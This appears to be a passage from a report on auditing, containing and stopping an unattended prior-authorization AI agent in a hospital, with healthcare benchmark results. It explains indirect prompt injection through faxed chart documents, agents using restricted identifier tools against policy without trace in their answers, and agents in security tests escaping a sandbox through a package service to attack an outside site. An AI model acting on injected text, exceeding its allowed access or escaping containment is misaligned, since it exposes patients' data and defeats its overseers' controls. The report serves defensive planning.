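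A record of the agent's tool calls made by ordinary software is stronger evidence than the agent's written reasoning. If the reasoning refers to a letter but the record has no entry for opening it, the officer should believe the record. For the same reason, the software that checked the rule must fill in the "rule" field. The model's statement that it followed the rule is not enough.

The hospital can sometimes test an explanation. Staff could run the same model ten times with the saved instructions and documents, then ten times without the note about home exercises. If the answer is "six weeks" in nine of the runs with the note and in none of the runs without it, the note almost certainly affected the answer. The test requires the exact text the model received and access to the same version of the model, which the vendor may have withdrawn by the time the insurer asks.

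Even a complete trajectory can be hard to interpret. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of three early automated methods on logs of tasks that groups of agents had failed. The best method found the step that caused the failure in only 14.2% of cases. Newer methods may do better, but a hospital should plan for a person to read the trajectory. That person's work will be much easier if each answer on the form links to its source.

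### How a hash chain reveals changes

An investigator also needs to know whether anybody has altered the log. The usual way to check uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code called a hash. The same text always produces the same code, but even a small change produces a completely different one. In practice, nobody can find two texts with the same code.

A hash chain links the entries by including each code in the calculation of the next:

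h_i = H(h_(i-1), entry_i)

Here H is the hash function, entry_i is the log entry at position i, h_i is its code, and h_(i-1) is the code of the entry before it. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. The following example has three entries and invented four-character codes; real codes are much longer.

| Position | Original entry | Stored code | Code recalculated after someone changes entry 2 |
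|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:14, read the letter: "five weeks" | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 9:16, saved the answer: "six weeks" | 42b9 | 9f30 |
| 3 | 9:17, sent the form to the insurer | e05d | 18a6 |

The log software calculates h_1 from h_0 and entry 1, which gives 7c1e. It then combines 7c1e with entry 2 to get 42b9, and 42b9 with entry 3 to get e05d. Suppose an employee later changes "six weeks" to "five weeks" in entry 2 to hide the error. An investigator who recalculates the chain gets 9f30 instead of 42b9. The code for entry 3 no longer matches either, although nobody changed that entry. Deleting or moving entry 2 would also cause a mismatch.

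The chain alone doesn't protect against somebody who controls the whole log. That person could change entry 2 and recalculate every later code, leaving a chain that looks intact, or remove the last few entries without breaking the chain. The hospital therefore must regularly store the latest code where the log's administrators cannot change it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain for this, but a hospital could instead send the code to an outside auditor every hour. If the auditor holds e05d and the hospital's log now shows 18a6 for the same entry, somebody has altered the log. Entries written since the last hourly code can still be changed undetected until the next code is sent.

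A hash chain also cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. In the example, it preserves the false answer "six weeks". It cannot reveal an action that the software never logged, either. Zhao therefore distinguishes a log's integrity (nobody has changed its entries) from its completeness (every action has an entry).

To check that the agent's log is complete, the hospital needs a second record that the agent doesn't write. HL7 expects both the program that sends a request and the server that answers it to log the event, and treats conflicts between their entries as a sign of a security problem. For submissions, the hospital can also use the insurers' receipts. If the agent's log lists 400 submissions and the insurers acknowledge 401, at least one submission is missing from the log. Staff have to match receipts and entries one to one, because a missing entry and an invented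 one would cancel out in the totals. Matching would still miss an action that appears in neither record.

Hospitals should not assume that a product has these protections. *From Agent Traces to Trust* found no established guarantee of tamper evidence in the descriptions of the systems it surveyed. Neither HIPAA's audit controls nor the EU AI Act's logging rule requires a hash chain. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues were still asking how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to link actions to a person's authorization, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a discussion paper from the US standards agency NIST.

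### Patient data in the log, and logs the vendor holds

Because the fuller record includes chart text, it needs tighter access limits than an ordinary access log. HL7 warns that even the prompts may contain sensitive information and need protection. The hospital should let only a few investigators and privacy staff open the full text, log each time they open it, and give the agent no access to it.

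Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend storing sensitive content separately and putting only its hash in the audit record. An investigator with permission can open the letter's text and check that its hash still matches the one in the record. When the retention period ends, the hospital can destroy the text without breaking the chain, because the chain contains only the hash. After that, the hospital can still show that the agent received some document at 9:14, but not what the document contained.

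A plain hash does not hide short or predictable information. If a patient number has eight digits, a computer can hash all 100 million possible numbers and find the one that matches the hash in the log. The hospital can prevent this by adding a secret key to the calculation and storing the key away from the log.

Sampling also reduces the amount of data stored. MedLog allows a compact record of every event and a detailed trace of only some, which works well for monitoring average performance. Sampling is a poor choice for an unattended agent that writes to patient records. If the hospital kept the full trajectory of one request in ten, it would have a 90% chance of lacking the one the insurer asked about. The hospital could sample searches that led to no action and keep the full trajectory whenever the agent changed a record or sent data out.

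The vendor often holds the most useful part of the log, including the prompts, the model's responses and the exact model version. It also has a stake in the outcome of an investigation into its product. Similarly, Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent that records itself can produce useful monitoring data, but cannot by itself provide proof that an outsider should accept. The hospital should therefore receive a copy of each entry within minutes and store it on its own systems.

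A hospital could route all traffic to the model through its own software, which would record every prompt and response independently of the vendor. The hospital would then depend on the vendor only for information that only the vendor has, such as which version of the model produced each response. The contract should require the vendor to include the version number with every response.

The hospital has to keep everything an investigator would need to interpret the trajectory. A trajectory from three years ago is much less useful if the hospital has discarded the old instructions, the submission rule or the insurer's questionnaire. These files are small and contain little or no patient data, so the hospital can keep every version for as long as it keeps the trajectories.

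### An acceptance drill

Before approving the agent, the hospital can test the audit trail by having an investigator reconstruct how one request was wrongly submitted. In a test environment with invented patients and a simulated insurer, staff can plant a note about home exercises and a letter that lists five weeks of therapy, then make the agent submit the form with the answer "six weeks". The investigator should not have helped build the agent, and should receive only the request number and access to the logs. One working day is a reasonable time limit.

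As Zhao recommends, the investigator writes down the claim to test before opening the logs. In this case, the claim is that the agent sent the form without approval only because the chart explicitly supported every answer, as version 3 of the submission rule requires. The investigator also lists the records that would settle the claim and who writes each one. Zhao allows three verdicts: supported, contradicted, or undecidable because a necessary record is missing.

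| What the investigator must establish | The hospital passes if |
|---|---|
| What started the work | The EHR and the agent's log show the same order, at consistent times |
| Which agent acted | The authorization server and the EHR both show the agent's own ID |
| What was running | The investigator can retrieve the exact instructions and identify the model version |
| What the model received | The stored text matches its hash, and the investigator can open the same version of each document |
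| Why the form went out | The software that checked the rule recorded the rule's version and the result |
| Who authorized it | The record names the person who gave the agent this authority, and shows whether anyone approved the form |
| What left the hospital | The insurer's copy matches the form and attachments in the log |
| Whether the log is intact | The chain matches the code held outside, and the checks detect one changed entry and one missing entry planted in a copy |
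| Which other requests are affected | The investigator can list every request with the same model, rule or clinic |

In the planted case, the investigator should find that the model received the correct text, "five weeks", but entered "six weeks" on the form and cited the letter, which contradicts that answer. The software released the form because it checked only that the cited passage existed, not that it supported the answer. The fix is to have the software compare the two numbers and hold the form if they differ.

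The hospital passes the drill if the investigator reaches this explanation from the records, even though the agent's submission was wrong. If the records can't settle every row of the table, the hospital fails, because a real investigator would lack the same evidence. The hospital should then repeat the drill without the vendor's logs. If the investigator can no longer tell what text the model received, the hospital needs its own copy of that text before the agent goes live.

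The last row of the table deserves the most time because the faulty check may have let through other patients' forms. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* describes how to find every output of a faulty model by searching for records that link to the model's description. This works only if the agent's software created those links each time. It would also miss the cause in this case, because the fault is in the rule check, not the model. The investigator also has to search by rule version, and then give staff a list of patients whose requests they need to correct.

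## Limiting what the agent can reach and stopping it

An audit trail helps staff work out what went wrong, but usually only after the agent has acted. Containment, which means technical limits on what the agent can open, change or send, limits how many patients a fault can affect before anyone notices. The hospital also needs a way to stop the agent and a plan for the work it leaves behind.

### Why text in a chart can mislead a model

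A language model receives everything as one long sequence of text, including the hospital's instructions, the insurer's questionnaire and a scanned letter from a clinic. Nothing in the model strictly separates commands from material to read. Developers can label the letter as untrusted, but the model may still follow a sentence in it as if the hospital had written it. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection. In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that someone could hide such instructions in imported notes or outside documents. They also cite a study in which instructions inside medical images made models worse at detecting cancer. A hospital can't easily keep this text out, since anyone who knows its fax number can send a page that may end up in a chart.

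A document can also mislead a model when no attacker is involved. A transfer letter may name the wrong side of the body, or a referring doctor may describe a new finding as already known. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on such cases in a simulated radiology department with invented patients. The agents recorded who had been told about a finding, prepared drafts for cancer case meetings and updated the status of follow-up scans. In almost half of the 1,638 trials, one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement.

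With only basic permissions in place, the agents made a serious error, such as recording a collapsed lung on the wrong side, in 14.9% of trials with clean records and 25.0% of trials with a misleading document. They opened that document in 83% of trials, whether or not an error followed, and cited it as the source for 58% of the seriously wrong statements they wrote. Most of the agents evidently read the document and relied on it.

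A warning in the model's instructions is text that the model reads along with everything else, and a persuasive document can outweigh it. Limits enforced by separate software don't depend on how the model interprets a document. If the firewall blocks an address, the agent cannot send a chart there, whatever the document says. But a firewall won't stop the agent from sending false information to an insurer it is allowed to contact.

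### What each layer limits and costs

**Isolation.** The hospital can run the agent in a sandbox, an environment with its own files and limited access to the rest of the computer. If the agent runs a harmful program there, the program cannot read the billing system's files on the same machine. Isolation slows the agent a little and adds some work for IT staff. It matters most for agents that write and run code. The invented prior-authorization agent doesn't need to do that, so the hospital can remove the ability and give it a few narrow tools, such as "search this patient's notes".

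*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) measured the effect of narrower tools on an agent built on GPT-5 as it worked through the 300 tasks of MedAgentBench. With two general tools that could send any GET or POST request, the agent broke at least one stated rule in 39% of tasks, although none of the tasks tried to provoke this. With eight specific tools, the share fell to 23%. When ordinary code also checked each call against 23 rules and refused any that broke them, no violations of those rules got through. The agent also completed more tasks, 67% instead of 59%, probably because each refusal explained the problem and the agent could try again. But a language model had written the rules, and code could enforce only 34 of the 57 relevant ones. It could not, for example, enforce a rule against making up information.

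An agent that holds a password or key can reveal it, so the hospital can instead keep credentials in a separate program called a proxy. The agent sends its request to the proxy, which adds the credential and forwards the request. Someone who took over the agent could misuse the proxy while they had control, but could not steal the key and use it elsewhere. The hospital then has one more service to maintain, and the agent cannot work while the proxy is down.

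A firewall can limit an agent to a list of permitted destinations. The hypothetical agent in this report needs to reach the EHR, the model vendor, the log server and the insurers. Blocking every other destination prevents it from pasting a patient's name into a public search engine. The firewall would not stop the agent from sending a file meant for one insurer to another, because both are on the list. The submission software should therefore take the recipient from the patient's insurance record, not from the model's output.

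An agent may be able to escape through any service it is allowed to use. OpenAI (2026) reported in July that agents in its security tests had escaped to the internet and attacked Hugging Face. The agents could at first reach only a service for installing software packages, and they got out through an unknown flaw in that service. The hospital therefore has to patch every service its agent can reach.

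**Access limited to the work queue.** A backend system's permissions typically cover a type of record, such as notes, for every patient. The hospital can narrow this access by routing the agent's EHR reads through a gateway that allows them only for patients with an open request in the queue. Physicians' orders must be the only way to add patients to the queue, because otherwise a misled agent could add anyone. The gateway takes work to build and will sometimes block a legitimate search, for example when a clinic's letter is filed under a duplicate record for the same patient.

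A written policy is a poor substitute for the gateway. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) ran 374,000 trials in which five models could use a restricted tool that returned names, addresses and other identifiers. Some tasks, such as staging kidney disease, did not require the tool. Many requests pressed the model to use it, for instance by claiming that someone had already approved every tool call. Under the strictest written policy, three models still used it unnecessarily in 1.3% to 6.7% of trials. In about half or more of those cases, the final answer contained none of the identifiers, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed them. Claude Opus 4.8 never used the tool unnecessarily, but under a milder policy it skipped 15.4% of the lookups that its tasks required.

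For one model, Lee and colleagues added a check before each use of the tool. Unnecessary access that left no trace in the answer fell from 3.72% of trials to almost zero. The check worked as well with a fixed rule based on the type of task as with a second AI model, but the rule was easy to apply because the researchers had already labeled which tasks needed identifiers. Their invented records also kept identifiers apart from clinical data, whereas a real therapy letter has the patient's name at the top.

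A **rate cap** limits how many charts the agent can open, or requests it can send, in a given time. It slows down misuse, but it also delays legitimate work when many orders arrive at once. *Towards a HIPAA Compliant Agentic AI System in Healthcare* (Neupane, Mittal and Rahimi, 2025) proposes a cap that also depends on how sensitive the data is. The software rates each item's sensitivity from 1 to 5, adds up the ratings in a session and multiplies the sum by the number of items accessed. It blocks further access above a limit, such as 10 for a billing clerk or 20 for a cardiologist. Three items rated 2 would score (2 + 2 + 2) × 3 = 18, which is over the clerk's limit. An agent that reads dozens of documents for each request would need a much higher limit, or a cap based simply on the number of patients.

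The agent can save each entry as a draft, which separate software checks before it takes effect. Eminovic and colleagues put their checks at this point. In their trials, 45% of serious errors arose when the agent wrote an entry and 55% when it reported the task complete, while none arose during retrieval. Serious errors occurred in 19.4% of trials with basic permissions, 16.7% with 11 fixed rules added, and 13.2% with the rules and a second model that checked each write. The effect of the rules alone was small enough that it could be due to chance.

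Even with both checks, 17.4% of trials with a misleading document ended in a serious error. A stronger checking model did not help either of the two agents the team tried it on. The false entries looked well supported, so a hospital should expect this layer to miss some of the agent's errors.

The checks also blocked correct entries 404 times over 546 trials, and these unnecessary blocks made up about two-thirds of all blocks. At that rate, the hypothetical agent's 400 daily requests would produce almost 300 unnecessary blocks. The agents in the study could revise blocked entries themselves, and they completed about as many tasks as before. If a nurse had to spend six minutes on each unnecessary block instead, this would take about 30 hours of staff time a day, nearly as much as approving every request.

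### Nine agents at a health technology company

Security faults on real machines can be much simpler than a model being misled. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a health technology company and a four-layer plan to contain them. The first three layers are isolation, a credential proxy and a list of permitted destinations for each type of agent. The fourth marks outside text as untrusted and gives the model reliable information about who sent each message. Maiti calls this layer the most brittle because it works only if the model follows instructions.

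An audit on March 11, 2026 found 12 credentials in a startup file on one machine, including keys for a code repository and for the cloud service that ran the model. On two machines, any program could read the file that held the agent's stored credentials. A third machine also had an exposed cloud key. Automated procedures fixed these four high-severity findings the same day, but did not fix a less serious problem, files containing access tokens on two machines. The other six of the nine agents had nothing worse than low-severity findings.

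Isolation reportedly slows the agent only slightly. It adds 2 to 5 milliseconds each time the agent opens a network connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Reading files takes 20% to 40% longer, which matters little when the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. The list of allowed destinations needs more attention from staff, because large online services often change their IP addresses and an outdated list blocks legitimate traffic.

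The account is weaker evidence for the four layers than its abstract suggests. Maiti is a vice president at Commure, a health technology company, and describes the agents as "our own production deployment". The abstract says the company had deployed the design, but a later section calls it the "current migration target". At the time of the audit, the machines still kept credentials in files and had no list of permitted destinations for each agent. The six clean results therefore show that the company had tidied up most of its machines, but they don't show that the four layers work. The abstract also describes a 90-day deployment, but the dated steps cover 36 days, from February 3 to March 11.

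Maiti's claims about coverage also conflict. Maiti compares the design with 11 case studies from an earlier experiment in which researchers attacked agents built on the same software. In the abstract, Maiti claims that the design covers all 11 cases, but in the conclusion the number is nine. The detailed table supports eight, because one case is only partly covered, one is out of scope, and one describes helpful behavior that needed no defense. The nine agents worked on research and development, operations and security audits. Maiti describes no clinical work, so the account does not show how these limits would affect an agent that reads charts all day.

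It is more useful on configuration drift, in which machines that should have the same settings gradually diverge. The company's agents ran different versions of the same software, and some machines had security controls that others lacked. If the invented hospital ran five copies of its agent and forgot to install the list of destinations on one, testing the other four would not reveal the gap.

A hospital can check for drift every night by comparing each machine's settings with the approved ones. It should also have each copy of the agent attempt several forbidden actions, such as opening a test chart outside the queue or contacting a blocked address, and confirm that the software blocks them. The company used another AI agent for its audits, but that agent needed access to all nine machines, which made it the most valuable target. An ordinary scanner could do the audits instead, as Maiti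 suggests, since comparing settings with a list requires no judgment.

### Removing identifiers before the model reads the text

A hospital can also reduce what the model vendor receives. Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *A HIPAA-Compliant Architecture for Agentic Clinical AI Systems*, tested a design over 107,800 runs on discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified hospital records. Access depends on the user's role, the type of data and the circumstances of each request. A filter removes identifiers from the text before it reaches the model, and then from the model's answer. The filter uses fixed patterns to find items such as Social Security numbers and a small language model to find names in running text. The design also keeps a log that nobody can alter.

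According to their abstract, these layers together "substantially" reduced exposure, kept the output useful for authorized roles and continued to work when the researchers injected instructions. The abstract gives no leakage rate, but the group's 2025 paper on an earlier version does. In that paper, Neupane and colleagues tested the filter on 500 notes containing 2,350 identifiers. Three identifiers remained after filtering, compared with 32 using only the fixed patterns and 24 using only the language model.

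That result is hard to reconcile with another in the same paper, that the filter found 97.6% of identifiers. At that rate, it would have missed about 56, not three. If the invented agent sent the model ten notes for each of 400 daily requests, the vendor would receive 24 identifiers a day at the lower miss rate and about 450 at the higher one.

The notes were also easier than real ones. MIMIC-IV contains no real identifiers, so the researchers had a language model invent some and insert them. Real notes contain misspelled names, nicknames and relatives' phone numbers. The 2025 tests did not include deliberate attacks. The access rules made the right decision for 99.1% of 200 simulated requests, in an average of 12.3 milliseconds. At an error rate of 0.9%, an agent making 4,000 reads a day would face 36 wrong decisions daily. A gateway that only checks whether a patient is in the queue should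 make fewer mistakes because its job is simpler.

For prior authorization, the model can work without the patient's name, and ordinary software can add it to the form afterwards. But the filter must not remove too much. In one example from Neupane and colleagues, it replaces the patient's age, diagnosis and year of diagnosis with placeholders. An agent needs dates to count weeks of physical therapy, so the hospital would have to keep them, and the filtered notes might then still count as PHI.

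### How many patients a misused agent could expose

Suppose the invented hospital has 500,000 charts, and an instruction in a faxed letter makes the agent open charts and disclose their contents. If the agent can open any chart, at a rate of one a second, it would expose 1,800 patients in 30 minutes. Limiting it to the day's 400 patients and 60 charts an hour would reduce that to at most 30.

The general formula is:

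patients exposed ≤ min(N, r × t)

Here N is the number of patients the agent is allowed to reach, r is the cap on charts per hour, and t is the number of hours until staff stop it. If both limits apply and staff stop the agent after half an hour, it could expose at most min(400, 60 × 0.5) = 30 patients. The table shows this maximum for each arrangement, assuming the queue holds 400 new patients each day.

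| Time until staff stop the agent | No limits | Queue only | Cap only | Queue and cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1,800 | 400 | 30 | 30 |
| 8 hours | 28,800 | 400 | 480 | 400 |
| 7 days | 500,000 | 2,800 | 10,080 | 2,800 |

The cap helps most if staff notice the misuse quickly; otherwise, the queue helps most. Even with both limits, an unnoticed fault would pass HIPAA's 500-person breach threshold on the second day.

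The figure of 30 depends on how the hospital builds the limits. The cap has to allow one chart a minute, because a cap that only counted charts per clock hour would let the agent open 60 at 9:59 and another 60 at 10:00. The agent must also start each request with an empty memory. Otherwise, misuse in the afternoon could expose every chart it had read since the morning. The same limits have to apply to any searchable copy of the records. *HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings* (2026) points out that software used to find relevant notes for a model often copies patient data into a separate index, which needs the same protection as the records.

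With a cap of 60 charts an hour, the agent needs six hours and 40 minutes to work through 400 requests. On a day with 500 orders it would need more than eight hours, so the queue should put urgent requests first.

Staff will notice misuse within 30 minutes only if something alerts them. An agent that is working properly should rarely request a chart outside its queue or try to contact a blocked address, so a few refusals in a row justify an alert. The hospital can also create a chart for an invented patient, which no task requires the agent to open, and treat any attempt to open it as a warning. These alerts would miss an agent that opens the right charts but sends false answers to the right insurers, so the hospital still has to check a sample of requests for those errors.

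### Who can stop the agent, and how

The hospital should let many people stop the agent but few restart it. Any member of the prior-authorization team, or the security staff on call, should be able to stop it without asking a manager. If they had to spend 20 minutes looking for an executive, the agent could expose another 20 patients' records. Stopping it unnecessarily for an hour would do much less harm. Restarting it should require approval from both the manager accountable for the agent and the security chief, after they have found the cause.

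The shut-off has to remove the agent's access, because the model might not follow a message telling it to stop. The authorization server stops issuing tokens, the proxy and the gateway refuse every request, and the firewall closes the agent's connections. If only new tokens were blocked, the old ones would keep working until they expired, which could take several minutes. Staff also have to disable any software that restarts the agent automatically, and they should keep the machine's files for investigators.

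A complete stop is often more than the problem requires. Tallam describes six ways to interrupt an agent:

- pause it;
- escalate the action to a person;
- narrow the agent's permissions;
- modify the action;
- defer the action until some condition is met;
- roll back an action that has already taken effect.

If the agent misreads letters from one clinic, staff can hold that clinic's requests and let the others continue. Tallam has tested the software that makes these decisions, but not a complete system with live agents.

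Tallam also recommends that the agent's actions fail closed, meaning that an action goes ahead only if every required check approves it. If the log server went down, the hypothetical agent would stop submitting requests until staff repaired the server. This protects the audit trail, but a minor technical fault can halt the whole service.

### Half-finished work

When the agent stops, its requests will be at different stages, and staff need to know what to do with each.

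| State of the request | What staff do |
|---|---|
| The order has arrived, but the agent has saved nothing | Move it to the manual queue |
| The agent has saved a draft | Check every answer against the chart, or start again |
| The agent may have sent the request, but the log has no receipt | Ask the insurer whether it arrived before sending it again |
| The insurer has not decided yet | Take over checking the status |
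| The insurer has asked for more documents | Reply before the insurer's deadline |
| The insurer has decided, but the order does not show it | Record the decision and tell the clinic |

A request without a receipt is the hardest to sort out, because the insurer may end up with two open requests for one scan if staff send it again, or none if they don't. The agent's software can make this easier by logging "about to send", with a unique number, before each submission. Staff can then give the insurer that number instead of searching by patient and date.

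Staff also need this list when the agent's machine is unavailable, so the hospital should keep the status of every request in the EHR or another system that stays running after the shut-off.

### Working by hand, and the harm of stopping

Completing the day's 400 requests by hand, at 20 minutes each, would take about 17 people. A hospital that has relied on an unattended agent for a year is unlikely to have that many available. Suppose it has a team of six, who can complete 144 requests a day. If 40 of the 400 are urgent, the team can finish those and 104 others, and 256 patients will wait. After three days, the backlog would be 768 requests.

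The rate cap then slows the recovery. If the agent works eight hours a day at 60 charts an hour, it can complete 480 requests a day, only 80 more than arrive, so clearing the backlog would take almost ten working days. Staff will be tempted to raise the cap, which would increase the number of patients a second fault could expose. Running the agent overnight at the usual cap would clear the backlog within a day, but a hospital should do this only if someone on duty can notice a problem and stop the agent.

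The manual fallback also requires employees to have their own logins for the insurers' portals, up-to-date copies of the insurers' rules, and enough recent practice to complete a form in 20 minutes. The hospital can keep them in practice by giving each team member a few requests to complete by hand every week. Keeping these employees costs money even when the agent works perfectly, so the hospital should subtract that cost from its expected savings.

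Stopping the agent delays care, so staff have to weigh that delay against the harm the agent is doing. If the agent makes a false statement in four requests a day, a complete stop would prevent those false statements but delay 256 other requests, so holding only the affected type of request would usually be better. If patient data are going to an unknown recipient, staff should stop the agent completely and immediately, since nobody can undo a disclosure and the manual team can take the urgent requests. Writing these two cases into the procedure would spare a night-shift employee from working out the answer alone.

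The hospital should practice shutting the agent off before approving it, then repeat the drill at irregular times, including on a weekend. In each drill, staff trigger an alert with a test chart and measure the time until the agent's last action. That time is the real value of t in the exposure formula. If it is 90 minutes, the same cap would allow the agent to expose 90 patients instead of 30, and the hospital would have to improve its alerts or lower the cap.

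## What benchmark scores show and what they miss

Containment and audit trails limit the damage from an agent's mistakes, but a hospital also needs to know how often the agent will make them. The vendor will probably offer a benchmark score as evidence. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed grading method, used to compare agents. In the main tests of multi-step work in health records, the best agents of early 2026 completed between 28% and 52% of tasks. Those averages don't show how widely results varied from task to task.

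### The newest results

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are among the strongest models of late 2026, but most of the detailed scores for work in health records come from models released that spring. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which the research institute Epoch AI gave these two models and four others real tasks from its own work. None of the six met the institute's standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and Astra lead its index of general capability. The tasks did not involve patients, but the result is a reason not to assume that an agent with a high general score can do a particular job alone.

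A score labeled medical may have the same weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* with 58 points. Medical knowledge counts for 25% of that index, and most of the rest comes from general office work, tool use and reasoning. None of its six components is described as testing work in patient records.

OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (November 2026) announces results on performance, safety and cost for agents that click and type in ordinary software. Its main example is close to the invented agent's job: finding the information an insurer needs in a patient's record and entering it in the insurer's portal to get an MRI authorized. CVS Health, Cigna, Abridge and Ambience are applying such agents to work including referrals and prior authorizations, according to *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test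 computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026). The headline of *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT for Healthcare* (Pennic, 2026) mentions "99% Clinical Safety Benchmarks". A hospital should ask whether such a percentage is the share of answers that were safe or the share of requests completed correctly.

HealthAdminBench gives a clearer picture of administrative work. A Stanford lab built it with Stanford Healthcare and Kinetic Systems. Its 135 tasks cover prior authorization, denied claims and orders for medical equipment, and the agent works in a simulated EHR, two simulated insurers' portals and a fax system. Steel.dev, a site that tracks agents' scores, lists these results among others:

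| Model | Setup | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | The researchers' standard setup, with screenshots only | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI's own computer-use system | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The researchers' standard setup, with screenshots only | 14.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The standard setup, with a text description of each page's buttons and fields | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's own computer-use system | 36.3% |
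| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic's internal version of the test | 45.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic's internal version of the test | 51.9% each |

The setup affected the score more than the choice of model did. In Anthropic's version, Mythos 5 completed nine more tasks than the smaller Sonnet 4.6. Giving Opus 4.6 a text description of each page helped it complete 50 more. Anthropic warns that its results are not directly comparable with the other results. It ran each task once, and Opus 4.8 graded some of the answers, including its own.

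Agents in the researchers' setup scored above 90% when given instructions written for the specific task. This is encouraging for a hospital with a narrow, repetitive job, because it could write such instructions itself. But a vendor can also use tailored instructions to prepare an impressive demonstration with an agent that would fail most unfamiliar tasks, so the hospital should ask whether anyone adjusted the instructions after seeing the test cases.

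A score can also look better if it counts steps instead of whole tasks. Stanford Medicine's *The 1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can't Yet Solve* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's system passed 82.8% of HealthAdminBench's subtasks, the best result in the original study, but completed only 26.7% of whole tasks. A task has 12.6 subtasks on average, and the agent must pass all of them. If errors fell at random, an agent with that subtask score would complete about 9% of tasks (0.828^12.6). GPT-5.4 did better because its errors were concentrated in some of the tasks. With random errors, completing 90% of such tasks would require passing about 99.2% of subtasks.

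### PhysicianBench and CHI-Bench

Two other tests cover longer work. Stanford researchers built *PhysicianBench* from electronic consultations, in which a primary care physician sends a question to a specialist, who reads the chart and replies in writing. Its 100 tasks span 21 specialties and take 27 tool calls each on average. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks. The records come from real Stanford patients, with identifying details removed and dates and some values changed.

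In one task, a patient with adrenal insufficiency, whose body makes too little of certain hormones, writes that they feel weaker and asks whether their hydrocortisone dose is right. The agent has to find the current dose and recent laboratory results, decide whether the dose is adequate, propose a new one, refer the patient to a cardiologist, and write a plan that includes what to do if the symptoms persist. Six of the benchmark's 670 checkpoints cover these steps. Ordinary code checks that the referral exists in the record, and a language model grades most of the rest. In a published run, Claude Opus 4.6 passed two of the six.

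An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. GPT-5.5, the best of 12 models, completed 46.3% of tasks in a single run. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 31.7%, and the best open-weight model reached 18.7%. These scores are lower than some from the year before because the tasks are harder. When MedAgentBench launched in 2025, the best score on its 300 mostly single-step tasks was 70%, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*.

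When GPT-5.5 failed a checkpoint that required clinical reasoning, it had more often left out a required detail, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a warning, than reached the wrong conclusion, which it seldom did. A physician who reads the agent's draft could add the missing detail, so the 46.3% probably understates how useful the agent would be as an assistant.

In another common failure, the agent wrote the right action in its note but never created the order. This is more dangerous in an unattended agent. The next clinician to read the note could reasonably assume that somebody had already referred the patient.

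The tasks in CHI-Bench are closer to the invented agent's work. The company Actava AI built the benchmark with researchers from universities and health systems, including Johns Hopkins Medicine. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) describes 75 administrative tasks, 25 in each of three areas: preparing prior authorizations for a hospital, reviewing requests for an insurer, and care management, in which a nurse contacts patients and plans their support. The agent works in a simulation of 20 healthcare applications and has a handbook of 1,290 documents on procedures, insurance rules and medical criteria. A person needs 21 steps on average to finish a task.

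The team tested 30 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. The best overall, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, completed 28.0% of tasks. With so few tasks, its true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 37%. GPT-5.5 did best on prior authorization, with 29.3%. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had set a new record, according to Backlist's *Claude Code sets a CHI-Bench healthcare-agent record*.

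Chen and colleagues sorted 5,886 failed runs by cause. Clinical reasoning errors accounted for 35.4%, and in another 23.3% the agent never took a required final action. Only 0.8% were hallucinations, the problem that most worried Basharat's audience of healthcare leaders. The agents often found the right evidence but misjudged whether it met the insurer's criteria. The invented agent makes the same kind of mistake when it reads a letter about five weeks of therapy and answers "six weeks".

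A separate experiment produced a much lower figure, 3.8%, averaged over two agents and the three areas. Each session contained the 25 tasks of one area, although the abstract describes the experiment as running all tasks in one session. In prior authorization, neither agent submitted any requests, but each passed 8% of the tasks, presumably those where the right outcome was not to submit. In the runs the team inspected, the agents typically had 21 cases open at once and finished few of them.

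A hospital's agent should start each request with an empty memory, so this result doesn't mean that it would complete 3.8% of its daily queue. But a vendor whose product keeps a single session open all day should have to show that its performance doesn't decline as the session goes on.

Chen and colleagues also connected a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent, both running on GPT-5.5. On 23 prior-authorization tasks, the success rate fell from 30.4% to zero. A task succeeded only if both agents passed every check, and in most cases the insurer's side failed to reach the medical director's decision. The result is therefore better evidence about automating the whole exchange than about automating the hospital's part of it.

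### What repeated runs reveal

A language model can give different answers to the same input, so researchers often run each task several times. The score pass@1 is the share of tasks an agent solves in a single run, averaged over the runs. The score pass^k is the share it solves in all of k runs. If task i has a probability p_i of success in any one run, then on average:

pass@1 = mean of p_i

pass^k = mean of (p_i)^k

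GPT-5.5 solved some PhysicianBench tasks dependably and others hardly ever. If every task had been equally difficult for it, each p_i would have been 0.463 and the expected pass^3 would have been 0.463³, or about 10%. If it had always solved 46.3% of the tasks and never solved the others, pass^3 would have been 46.3%. The observed figure was 28%, about halfway between the two.

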